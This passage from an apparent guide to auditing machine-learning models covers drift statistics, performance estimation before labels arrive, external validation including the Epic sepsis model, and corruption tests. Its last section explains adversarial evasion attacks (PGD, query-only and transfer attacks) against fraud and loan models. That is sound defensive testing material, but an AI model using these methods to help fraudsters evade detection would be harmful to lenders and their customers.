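| Lowest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.133 |

The index is about 0.13, which by the usual cut-offs means the lender's applicants have changed a little. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes these cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring.

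The result depends partly on the bands. If the auditor merged the four bands into two, the shares would go from 50% and 50% to 35% and 65%, and the index would fall to 0.09, which counts as "no substantial change". The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the periods. An auditor should therefore fix the bands along with the reference period.

A more serious criticism, which du Pisanie and colleagues discuss, is that Lewis's cut-offs are the same for every sample size and number of bands. Small samples vary a lot by chance, so with ten bands and only 100 new applications, the index would exceed 0.1 about one time in three even if nothing had changed.

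Singh (2026) measured the problem in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, using about 30,000 records with 14 features from a standard dataset on adults' incomes. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a batch of records from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With a cut-off of 0.2 and 50 records a day, the PSI produced a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it produced false alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it produced none.

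The invented lender has the opposite problem, because with 50,000 applications in each period, chance alone would almost never push the index above 0.001. An index of 0.09 would reflect a real change, even though it is below the cut-off. With samples this large, the cut-offs can only help the auditor judge whether a change is large.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test avoids the choice of bands. If F(v) is the share of cases with a value of v or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

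D = maximum over all values v of | F_old(v) − F_new(v) |

In the income example, 50% of the old applicants were in the two lowest bands, compared with 35% of the new ones, so D is at least 0.15. The auditor then calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same population. A p-value below 5% conventionally counts as statistically significant. For two samples of n cases each, this happens when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 13.6 percentage points with 200 applications from each period and 0.9 points with 50,000.

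Large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, and the bank would have to conclude that its customer base has changed.

They suggest measuring the change by its effect size, which doesn't depend on how many cases the auditor has. For each band, the auditor divides the change in share by √(old share × (1 − old share)), then averages the results, weighted by the old shares. The bank's effect size is 0.01, far below 0.1, the limit du Pisanie and colleagues propose for practical significance. The effect size for the invented lender's incomes is 0.17, which is above the limit, although the same change counts as small under Lewis's rule. Both limits are rules of thumb, and neither is based on the model's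 performance.

Testing many inputs makes false alarms more likely. If the invented lender's model uses 40 independent inputs and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a change in any input now counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.125%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% at most, but makes real changes harder to detect in small samples. The correction makes little difference in large samples. For example, a gap of 1.2 points would still be significant with 50,000 applications from each period.

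Singh's results are less reliable here than for the PSI. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it. The KS counts are also suspiciously low. Testing even one feature at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh found at most 0.4.

The KS test needs ordered values. For an input without an order, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch, an auditor can use the PSI or a chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected if nothing had changed.

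### Comparing all the inputs together

Testing each input separately misses changes in how the inputs combine. Suppose the invented lender's high earners used to be mostly over 40 and are now mostly under 25, while the overall mix of ages and incomes stays the same. Separate tests on age and income would not detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole applications. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases a and b, commonly

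k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² ÷ σ )

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the cases across all their inputs, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Identical cases score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The auditor then calculates

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The averages cover only pairs of different cases. If old and new applications come from the same population, an old application is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. If the populations differ, cases tend to be more similar to others from their own period than to those from the other period, and the result is positive. To test whether a positive result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times, recalculates the MMD each time, and counts how often it is at least as large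 as the original result.

MMD can understate a change in one input when many others have stayed the same. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, MMD with its standard settings detected almost nothing, while the KS test flagged a shift on up to 90% of the days. MMD is also slow, because it compares every case with every other. Two months of the invented lender's data would produce about five billion pairs, so an auditor would have to work with a sample.

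A domain classifier is easier to explain to a client. The auditor labels each case "old" or "new", trains a second model on half of the cases to tell the two apart, and tests it on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new cases, a classifier that cannot tell them apart will be right about 50% of the time. If the classifier does better than chance would explain, the data have changed. The auditor can then look at the cases it most confidently labels "new" to see what is unusual about them.

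This test can also mislead. If the auditor forgets to remove the application date, the classifier will separate the periods perfectly, whether or not anything relevant has changed. Sample size matters here too. With two months of the invented lender's data, half of it held back for testing, an accuracy of 50.5% would be statistically significant even though the two months would be almost indistinguishable.

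### Comparing the model's outputs

The auditor next applies the same tests to the model's scores. At release, the invented lender's model flagged about 1,895 of 50,000 applications a month, or 3.8%, made up of 410 frauds and 1,485 false alarms. If the model now flagged 6% at the same threshold, the auditor would know that something had changed, but couldn't tell from the scores alone whether frauds or false alarms had increased.

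An average score can hide a change in the applicants. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two inputs that shift at the same time, one raising applicants' predicted risk and the other lowering it, so the average stays about the same. An analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that the applicants have not changed. An auditor should therefore compare the full distribution of scores.

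*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of detection methods, provides evidence that outputs are worth testing. The researchers took two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and shifting the images, and removing some of the images of one class. They also varied the share of images affected, from 10% to 100%, and gave each detection method between 10 and 10,000 altered test images. The figures show the share of shifts that four of the methods detected.

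| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw images | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the raw images | 28% | 55% | not tried |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall, and separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. With 10,000 images, even the best method missed about a fifth of the shifts. However, these were image classifiers that each produced ten output probabilities, and an auditor has much less to test in a fraud model that produces a single score.

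Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven streams of real data, including electricity market records and gas sensor readings. They inserted a known change at a random point and repeated each test 50 times. Most of the detectors monitor the model's errors, so they need the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which the hypothetical lender doesn't have.

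One detector, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. It came first on every dataset when the researchers suddenly rearranged the input columns. When they changed the correct answers and left the inputs alone, it did badly, as expected, with an average rank of 13.1 out of 14. More surprisingly, it also did badly (12.7) when they removed every record with an above-average value of one input, so an auditor who monitors inputs may still miss a change in them. Most of the detectors did worse when the change was gradual.

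### Harmful and harmless shift

A model can stay accurate under a large shift if it has learned the relation between input and answer well enough across the new range of inputs. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests for shift correctly detected one, but the classifier recognised the objects as well as before. They also found a shift between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and it did no noticeable harm either.

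The invented lender's new income mix could be just as harmless. If the model detects fraud equally well in all four income bands, a larger share of applicants in the top band won't lower its recall. An input that barely affects the scores can also change completely without consequences. According to Leest and colleagues, measures of drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance, but engineers rely on them because they have nothing better while they wait for labels.

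A small shift in the inputs can cause a large drop in performance. Frauds make up 1% of the invented lender's applications. Suppose all 500 frauds used to claim an income in the lowest band and now claim one in the highest. The lowest band would shrink from 25% to 24% of applications and the highest would grow to 26%. The PSI would be only 0.0008, and the gap of one percentage point would not be statistically significant in a KS test corrected for 40 inputs. Recall could still collapse if the model had learned to associate fraud with low incomes. Finding little shift in the inputs is therefore very weak evidence that a system for detecting rare cases still works.

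Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to use only a few labels to find out whether a shift is harmful. A domain classifier picks the cases most typical of the new data, people label them with the correct answers, and the auditor checks how often the model got them right. For the invented lender, fraud investigators could examine the 200 applications that look least like the old ones. This would quickly reveal a serious problem among unusual applicants, but it wouldn't estimate overall recall, because the auditor chose these cases for being unusual.

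### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

A model's scores can stand in for the missing answers if they are calibrated, which means that among applications with a score of 20%, about one in five is fraudulent. Adding up the scores then gives the expected number of frauds, and

estimated recall = sum of the scores of flagged applications ÷ sum of all scores

At release, calibrated scores would have added up to about 410 for the flagged applications and 90 for the rest, which gives 410 ÷ 500 = 82%.

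Many models need an adjustment first, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant of 2, for example, lowers a confidence of 98% to 87.5%. Developers choose the constant so that average confidence on labelled reference data matches actual accuracy.

A related method corrects the error estimate instead of the model's scores. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses it as a baseline, called DoC (difference of confidences). The method takes the error rate on the reference data and adds any increase in the model's average uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. If the model had a 5% error rate and 3% average uncertainty on the reference data,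 and its average uncertainty is now 6%, the estimated error rate is 5 + (6 − 3) = 8%.

These methods usually estimate accuracy, which is nearly useless for a system that looks for rare cases. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adds that models trained on unbalanced data are typically overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so applying the same correction to both can make these errors worse. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and also estimates recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). They tested it on six tasks in 6,572 settings and report estimation errors 43% smaller than with earlier methods on real-world classification. But they worked with images and mainly studied changes in how the images were taken, such as a different scanning protocol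 at another hospital. Such changes don't alter the correct answer for a patient, so these results are not evidence that MOVAL works under concept shift.

A model calculates its scores from the inputs alone, so the scores cannot reflect a change in what those inputs mean. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary applicants, and 30 of the 410 frauds that the invented lender's model used to catch now get the average score of an unflagged application, about 0.2%. Their scores add less than 0.1 in total to the expected number of missed frauds, while the real number rises from 90 to 120. True recall drops to 76%, but the estimate stays above 80%, so the lender would seem to meet its claim.

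Another approach, importance weighting, recalculates performance on the old labelled cases, weighting each kind of case by how much more or less common it has become. In the income example, an old application from the lowest band would count as 0.6 of a case (15 ÷ 25) and one from the highest band as 1.6 cases. The method assumes the change is a covariate shift.

Leest and colleagues tested that assumption on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. When they increased the share of customers who rarely used the service, importance weighting estimated the score with an average error of only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers, including many who were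 still listening. Zero recorded activity no longer reliably meant that a customer had stopped listening, and the error of importance weighting rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

A method based on the opposite assumption, that the recorded inputs had changed but the customers' behaviour had not, did well on the database fault (0.05) and very badly on the real change in customers (0.41). An auditor therefore can't tell which estimate to believe without knowing which kind of change has occurred.

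Open-source software can do many of these calculations. According to *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), the D3Bench benchmark compared three such tools and found that Evidently AI was best at detecting drift in general, while NannyML was best at identifying when a shift occurred and estimating its effect on accuracy. An auditor can reasonably use such estimates as an early warning or to decide where to look first, but needs confirmed fraud cases to decide whether the invented lender has met its claim.

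### Measuring recall on recent frauds

Recall measured on the most recent frauds is too high, because missed frauds come to light late. Suppose the model catches 370 of a month's 500 frauds, and staff confirm them within days. If only half of the 130 missed frauds have come to light when the auditor counts, recall appears to be 85% (370 ÷ 435) when it is really 74%. The auditor therefore has to use applications old enough for most bad loans to have gone wrong, so the result describes the model's performance some months ago.

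Some frauds never enter the records. If the lender rejects an application for another reason, such as low income, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Investigators could look for frauds that the lender has missed altogether by checking a random sample of unflagged applications, but with 130 frauds among about 48,000 such applications, a sample of 1,000 would include only about three.

For the invented lender, the auditor takes a random sample of 200 confirmed frauds from the latest applications that are old enough. The auditor then sets the threshold so that the model flags 3% of legitimate applications from the same period, as the claim requires, and counts how many of the 200 score above it. The model catches 148, or 74%, compared with 82% at release. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 67.5% to 79.6%. Since even the upper limit is below 80%, the claim fails under both the "shown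 to pass" rule and the more lenient "not shown to fail" rule.

The model failed narrowly in statistical terms. If it had caught 149 frauds, the upper limit would have been just over 80% and the verdict "undecided". The auditor should also check whether a single gang submitted many of the 200 frauds, and draw a larger sample if so. These caveats don't help the lender much, because the best single estimate of recall is still 74%, six points below what the lender claimed. At that rate, the model misses 130 frauds in a month with 500, which is 40 more than at release.

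## Testing performance under conditions not yet met

The invented lender's model has already failed its claim on current applications, but that result covers only the shift so far. Next year a recession might bring in applicants unlike any the model has processed, or a credit bureau might change its records. If the parties listed such changes in the claim, the auditor has to test for them before they happen. The auditor can use data from somewhere the change has already happened, alter the mix of existing cases, or alter the cases themselves.

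### Borrowing data from elsewhere

In external validation, testers run a finished model on data from a place not used in its development. This is the strongest test of unfamiliar conditions in the published literature, because data from another hospital or a newer camera contain real combinations of changes, including some that testers would not think to simulate. Data from an unusual period, such as the last recession, can serve the same purpose if the model was not trained on them. The bank that buys the invented lender's loans may also hold fraud records from other lenders that testers could use.

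The new data have to come from a site that supplied none of the training data. Suppose developers pool images from five hospitals, train on most of them and test on a random tenth. The test contains no new hospital, and a model can learn to recognise the hospitals it was trained on. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models that turn images of tissue into features for other software to use. For three of these models, a simple classifier could use the features to identify which medical centre an image came from with about 99% accuracy. Models that were better at identifying cancer types also tended to be better at identifying the centre, so part of their apparent skill may come from quirks of the centre and disappear at a new one.

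Auditors without data from a second site can approximate it with the data they have. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) splits existing tissue images into deliberately dissimilar groups, so that a model is tested on images unlike those it trained on.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known external validation concerns a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

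In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated in time.

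Dataset shift doesn't explain the whole gap. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. An auditor who borrows another lender's records faces the same problem, since that lender may count only proven frauds while the invented lender also counts suspected ones. The auditor should apply one definition to both datasets before calling any difference a drop in performance.

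Results at a single site can also be unrepresentative. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. But across nine hospitals in one of these studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Epic's index of patients' risk of deteriorating did about as well as the company reported, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.80, while its end-of-life index scored 0.76 instead of 0.89.

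Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had retrained and installed the new model.

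| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time, Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But the thresholds varied a lot between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

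The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period, so the study excluded them. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining 70% comes to only 42% of all sepsis cases. Staff would also have to deal with 20 to 34 false alarms for each alert that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

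The study cannot show how well the model works without retraining. Its results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because staff saw the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the study later counted as evidence of sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version silently, so that it scored patients but clinicians never saw the scores. In 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, its AUROC was 0.89 with the definition of sepsis it had trained on, and 0.94 and 0.85 with two other standard definitions for the same patients. If the invented lender wanted to start lending in a new country, it could also run its model silently, scoring applications there for several months before relying on the model.

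### Weak groups behind a good average

The AUROC averaged 0.89 but differed greatly between groups of patients. It was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all sepsis cases. Most of the other visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Ranking a seriously ill patient above one of them is easy, and these easy comparisons raised the average. As Dutta and colleagues point out, admitted patients are also harder to tell apart because most of them are ill.

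Worst-group performance is the lowest result among the groups an auditor examines. Suppose a hospital has a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays and requires a recall of at least 85%.

| X-ray machine | Pneumonia cases | Cases caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Portable | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model passes with 90%, but its recall is 54% in the worst group, patients examined with portable machines. Staff use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the model misses nearly half of the cases among the people who most need a diagnosis.

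The auditor can use the same table to estimate recall for a different mix of patients. If half of all pneumonia cases needed a portable machine during an epidemic, recall would be 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 54% = 74%. Auditors use the same importance weighting for shifts already under way, but here they choose the weights to represent a possible future. The estimate assumes that recall on each type of machine stays the same, which may be optimistic if rushed staff take worse X-rays.

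Often nobody knows which mix to expect. The auditor can then choose a minimum group size, as a share α of all cases, and look for the worst group that is at least that large:

worst-subgroup performance = minimum, over all groups containing at least a share α of cases, of the performance in that group

With α at 10%, the worst group is the 100 portable cases, with a recall of 54%. With α at 20%, the group also includes 100 typical cases from the fixed machines, and its recall is 74%. For a given α, future overall recall cannot fall below the worst group's recall as long as no kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common (five times, if α is 20%) and recall for each kind stays the same.

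The parties have to decide what counts as a group. If any set of cases qualified, the worst 10% would be the 100 cases the model missed, and recall would be zero. The parties should therefore define groups by characteristics that someone could know in advance, such as the machine, the ward or the patient's age.

An auditor who searches enough groups will find some that look bad by chance, as happens with tests on many inputs. To avoid being misled, the auditor can look for weak groups in one half of the data and measure their recall in the other.

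Small groups are also a problem for the invented lender. A tenth of the auditor's 200 confirmed frauds is only 20, and if the model caught 14 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate would run from 48% to 85%. To narrow this interval, the auditor would need more confirmed frauds or a larger minimum group size.

### Simulated faults at graded severity

If no suitable data exist, the auditor can create them with a corruption test, which adds a defined fault to real cases and makes it gradually more severe. Testers of image models add blur, noise or artificial fog. For the invented lender, an auditor could delete the credit bureau's record from 1% of applications, then 5%, 20% and 50%, and measure recall each time.

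The auditor must also decide whether to reset the threshold. If the fault would last only a few hours, the lender wouldn't have time to reset it, so the auditor should leave it unchanged and report both recall and false alarms. If the change would be permanent, such as the loss of a data supplier, it is more realistic to reset the threshold to flag 3% of legitimate applications.

Auditors should report performance at each level of severity, because an average can hide a collapse at one of them. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of image classifiers changed with severity, so the best model under a mild change was not always the best under a strong one. If the invented lender's bureau has never had more than 5% of records missing from what it returns, recall with 5% missing matters much more than recall with 50% missing.

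The usual summary measure is the drop from baseline, which is performance on normal data minus performance under the new condition. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested control models on simulated robots. FastWAM completed 97.8% of tasks in normal conditions and 70.1% when conditions changed during the task, a drop of 27.7 points. π0.5 fell from 93.3% to 73.8%, a drop of 19.5 points. A buyer who looked only at normal performance would have chosen FastWAM, which did worse than π0.5 when conditions changed.

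A drop in performance is meaningless if the baseline is poor. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested a head-scan classifier on data from an outside source. Its AUROC was 0.47 on the original scans, no better than guessing, and rose to between 0.64 and 0.75 after the researchers added simulated noise. The classifier didn't work on the original scans, and the rise reflects only how strongly its output depends on the style of the image. Reported alone, the negative drop could be mistaken for extreme robustness, so an auditor should always report the baseline and the result under stress beside it.

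Faults can also occur together. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tested algorithms that learn to control simulated machines by trial and error, including some designed to withstand change. When several conditions changed at once, the two strongest algorithms fell below half their normal performance, and the combination did more damage than any single change. The hypothetical lender's auditor could test a recession combined with a credit bureau failure, for example, but testing every combination would take too long.

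### Whether simulated faults predict real ones

Researchers have compared simulated and real conditions mainly for images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tested each model on 15 artificial corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the models' scores on the artificial and real images would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

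| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the artificial and real images looked different to people. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicted it better. A corruption's name, or its resemblance to a real condition, is therefore weak evidence that it tests performance in that condition.

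Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that corruptions are a reliable proxy when comparing models. This is a reasonable reading of the average, since a high correlation means that models that do well on artificial images also tend to do well on real ones. But auditors usually need to know how far a particular model's performance will fall, which the correlation doesn't show. The hypothetical lender's auditor, for example, has only one model to judge. The study also used only the middle level of severity.

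More realistic simulations seem to work better. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used a generative model to alter chest X-rays and mammograms within the range of plausible clinical variation. These images predicted more consistently than ordinary corruptions whether performance would rise or fall on real data from elsewhere, and roughly how large each change would be relative to others. The paper does not claim that the images predict exact performance, and it leaves their evaluation by radiologists to future work.

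How a change is simulated can matter as much as the type of change. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the robot model LingBot-VA completed 6.3% of tasks under fixed camera changes, but 60.8% when the camera changed during the task. For another type of change, the pattern reversed: it completed 56.7% under the fixed version and 29.2% when the change happened during the task. An auditor who had tested only one version of each change would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other version.

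There is less evidence about models that use tabular data, as most fraud models do. Nguyen and Do (2025) note in *RAISE* that standard robustness benchmarks have focused on areas such as computer vision and left tabular data comparatively unexplored. The invented lender's auditor should therefore treat a failure under simulated faults as a reason to investigate, and a pass as weaker evidence than a good result on another lender's applications.

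### Keeping the conditions plausible

A failure matters little if the condition that caused it could never occur. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a paper on models that predict how road users will move, warns that lower performance in tests with simulated hostile drivers may reflect implausible movements instead of a real weakness in the model. *Statement 28* of the Australian government's standard for its agencies requires tests with simulated edge cases and under extreme conditions, but doesn't specify which ones, so testers have to judge which are plausible.

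Operating logs are a good place to start because they record how often something went wrong and how badly. Suppose the invented lender's logs show that the credit bureau failed to return 4% of records on its worst day. The auditor might then test with 1%, 4% and 10% of records missing, with the last level as a safety margin. Incident records help the auditor choose which faults to test. If a software update once turned monthly incomes into yearly ones, the auditor can introduce the same error and see whether the model or the surrounding software handles it.

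Domain experts can reject impossible cases. A program that changes one field at a time might produce a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the lender's fraud investigators would spot this immediately. Experts should also check that the correct answer still holds after the alteration. If a radiologist can no longer see the pneumonia in a blurred X-ray, the model's failure to find it is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. To check the experts' own judgment, the auditor can mix altered and real cases and ask them which are which.

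Experts can also judge whether an existing test measures anything relevant. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that medical AI models with similar benchmark scores behaved very differently when, for example, information was missing or the format of a question changed. The study then had clinicians assess what six medical benchmarks actually tested.

Logs, incident records and experts' memories all come from the past, so an auditor who relied on them alone would miss changes that have never happened before. The auditor should therefore include a few conditions beyond anything on record, such as a week with no data from the credit bureau. Before testing, the parties should agree which conditions count towards the verdict and which the auditor will use only to find where the model fails.

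## Attack tests on models that classify or score

Missing credit records affect honest and fraudulent applications alike, but a fraudster looks for the change that gets an application approved. Auditors therefore have to search for the most damaging changes. They take cases the model gets right and look for altered versions it gets wrong, called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls this kind of attack evasion. Researchers were fooling spam filters this way in 2004, and the subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks.

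### Turning the threat model into a test

The threat model defines what counts as a success, which inputs testers may alter and by how much, which methods they may use, and how many tries they get for each case. Testers often assume an attacker who knows everything about the model. If that attacker fails, one who can make the same changes but knows less should fail too. But an attack that works with full knowledge may be out of reach for someone who knows less. For example, testers with a copy of the invented lender's model might find a combination of answers that gets a fraudulent application approved, but a fraudster who sees only approvals and rejections may never find it. An auditor should therefore report which attacker each result applies to.

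Real attackers often use crude methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation. A test should include such tricks, and the invented lender's fraud investigators could supply a list.

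### Searching for the worst case

For a single case x with correct answer y, the tester's task is to

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in A(x)

As before, f is the model, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can produce. If x is a fraudulent loan application, the penalty rises as the model's score falls, so the tester looks for the version with the lowest score.

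In research on images, A(x) usually contains every picture within a fixed distance of the original. For example, testers might let the brightness of each pixel change by up to 8 levels out of 255, which people barely notice. They can't try every such picture, so they follow the gradient. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇ℓ(f(x_t), y)) )

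The gradient ∇ℓ shows, for each part of the input, whether raising it would increase the penalty. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, and η is the size of the step. The projection Π moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing, since a larger penalty is the aim.)

Suppose each step changes a pixel by 2 levels, and the gradient shows that brightening the first pixel and darkening the second would increase the penalty. After four steps, both pixels have reached the limit of 8 levels, and the projection cancels any further step in the same direction. The tester recalculates the gradient at every step because the best direction can change. Testers also restart from several random points because the search can stall at a picture that is better than similar ones but not the best within the limit.

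An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole allowance in a single step. It is much quicker, but it misses any adversarial example that the attacker can reach only by changing direction.

### Attacks without access to the model's internals

Attackers who cannot see the gradient can estimate it if the system returns a score. They raise each input slightly in turn, querying the system each time to see how much the score changes. For a model with 40 inputs, this takes about 40 extra queries per step of the attack.

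The invented lender reveals only its decision, which gives the attacker less to work with. Boundary Attack starts from an input that already gets the wanted answer and gradually changes it toward the one the attacker wants to submit, keeping only changes that still get that answer. HopSkipJump, a later version, needs fewer queries. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-only attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily make that many queries to an online service with no limit on use, but a fraudster who gets ten tries has far too few.

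Such a fraudster can instead practise on a substitute model and submit only the inputs that fooled it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such attacks transfer to other models, using a large dataset of accepted and rejected loan requests. One target was XGBoost, a widely used type of model made of decision trees.

| Model used to prepare the altered records | XGBoost's recall |
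|---|---|
| None (records unaltered) | 67.9% |
| XGBoost itself | 10.3% |
| VIME | 10.2% |
| TabNet | 24.2% |
| Random forest | 42.1% |
| STG | 58.5% |

VIME and STG are neural networks for tabular data. Attacks developed on VIME would have done as much damage to XGBoost as attacks developed on XGBoost itself, but attacks developed on STG would have done little. Similarity to the target was a poor guide to choosing a substitute. A random forest consists of decision trees, as XGBoost does, yet it was a worse substitute than VIME. Testers should try several substitutes before they conclude that attacks don't transfer.

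These substitute models were trained on the same dataset as the target, which a real fraudster wouldn't have. But in a test on hospital records, attacks on two newer models worked nearly as well with a tenth of the target's training data as with all of it.

### Realistic changes to tabular data

Limiting how far an altered input can be from the original works for images because a slightly altered picture is still a valid picture. In a table, the size of a change may not reflect how hard it is to make. A loan application form won't accept 2.5 children, even though that is close to 2, but a fraudster can easily type an income of £90,000 instead of £30,000. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, adds that experts or automated checks can often spot alterations that break the rules connecting different fields.

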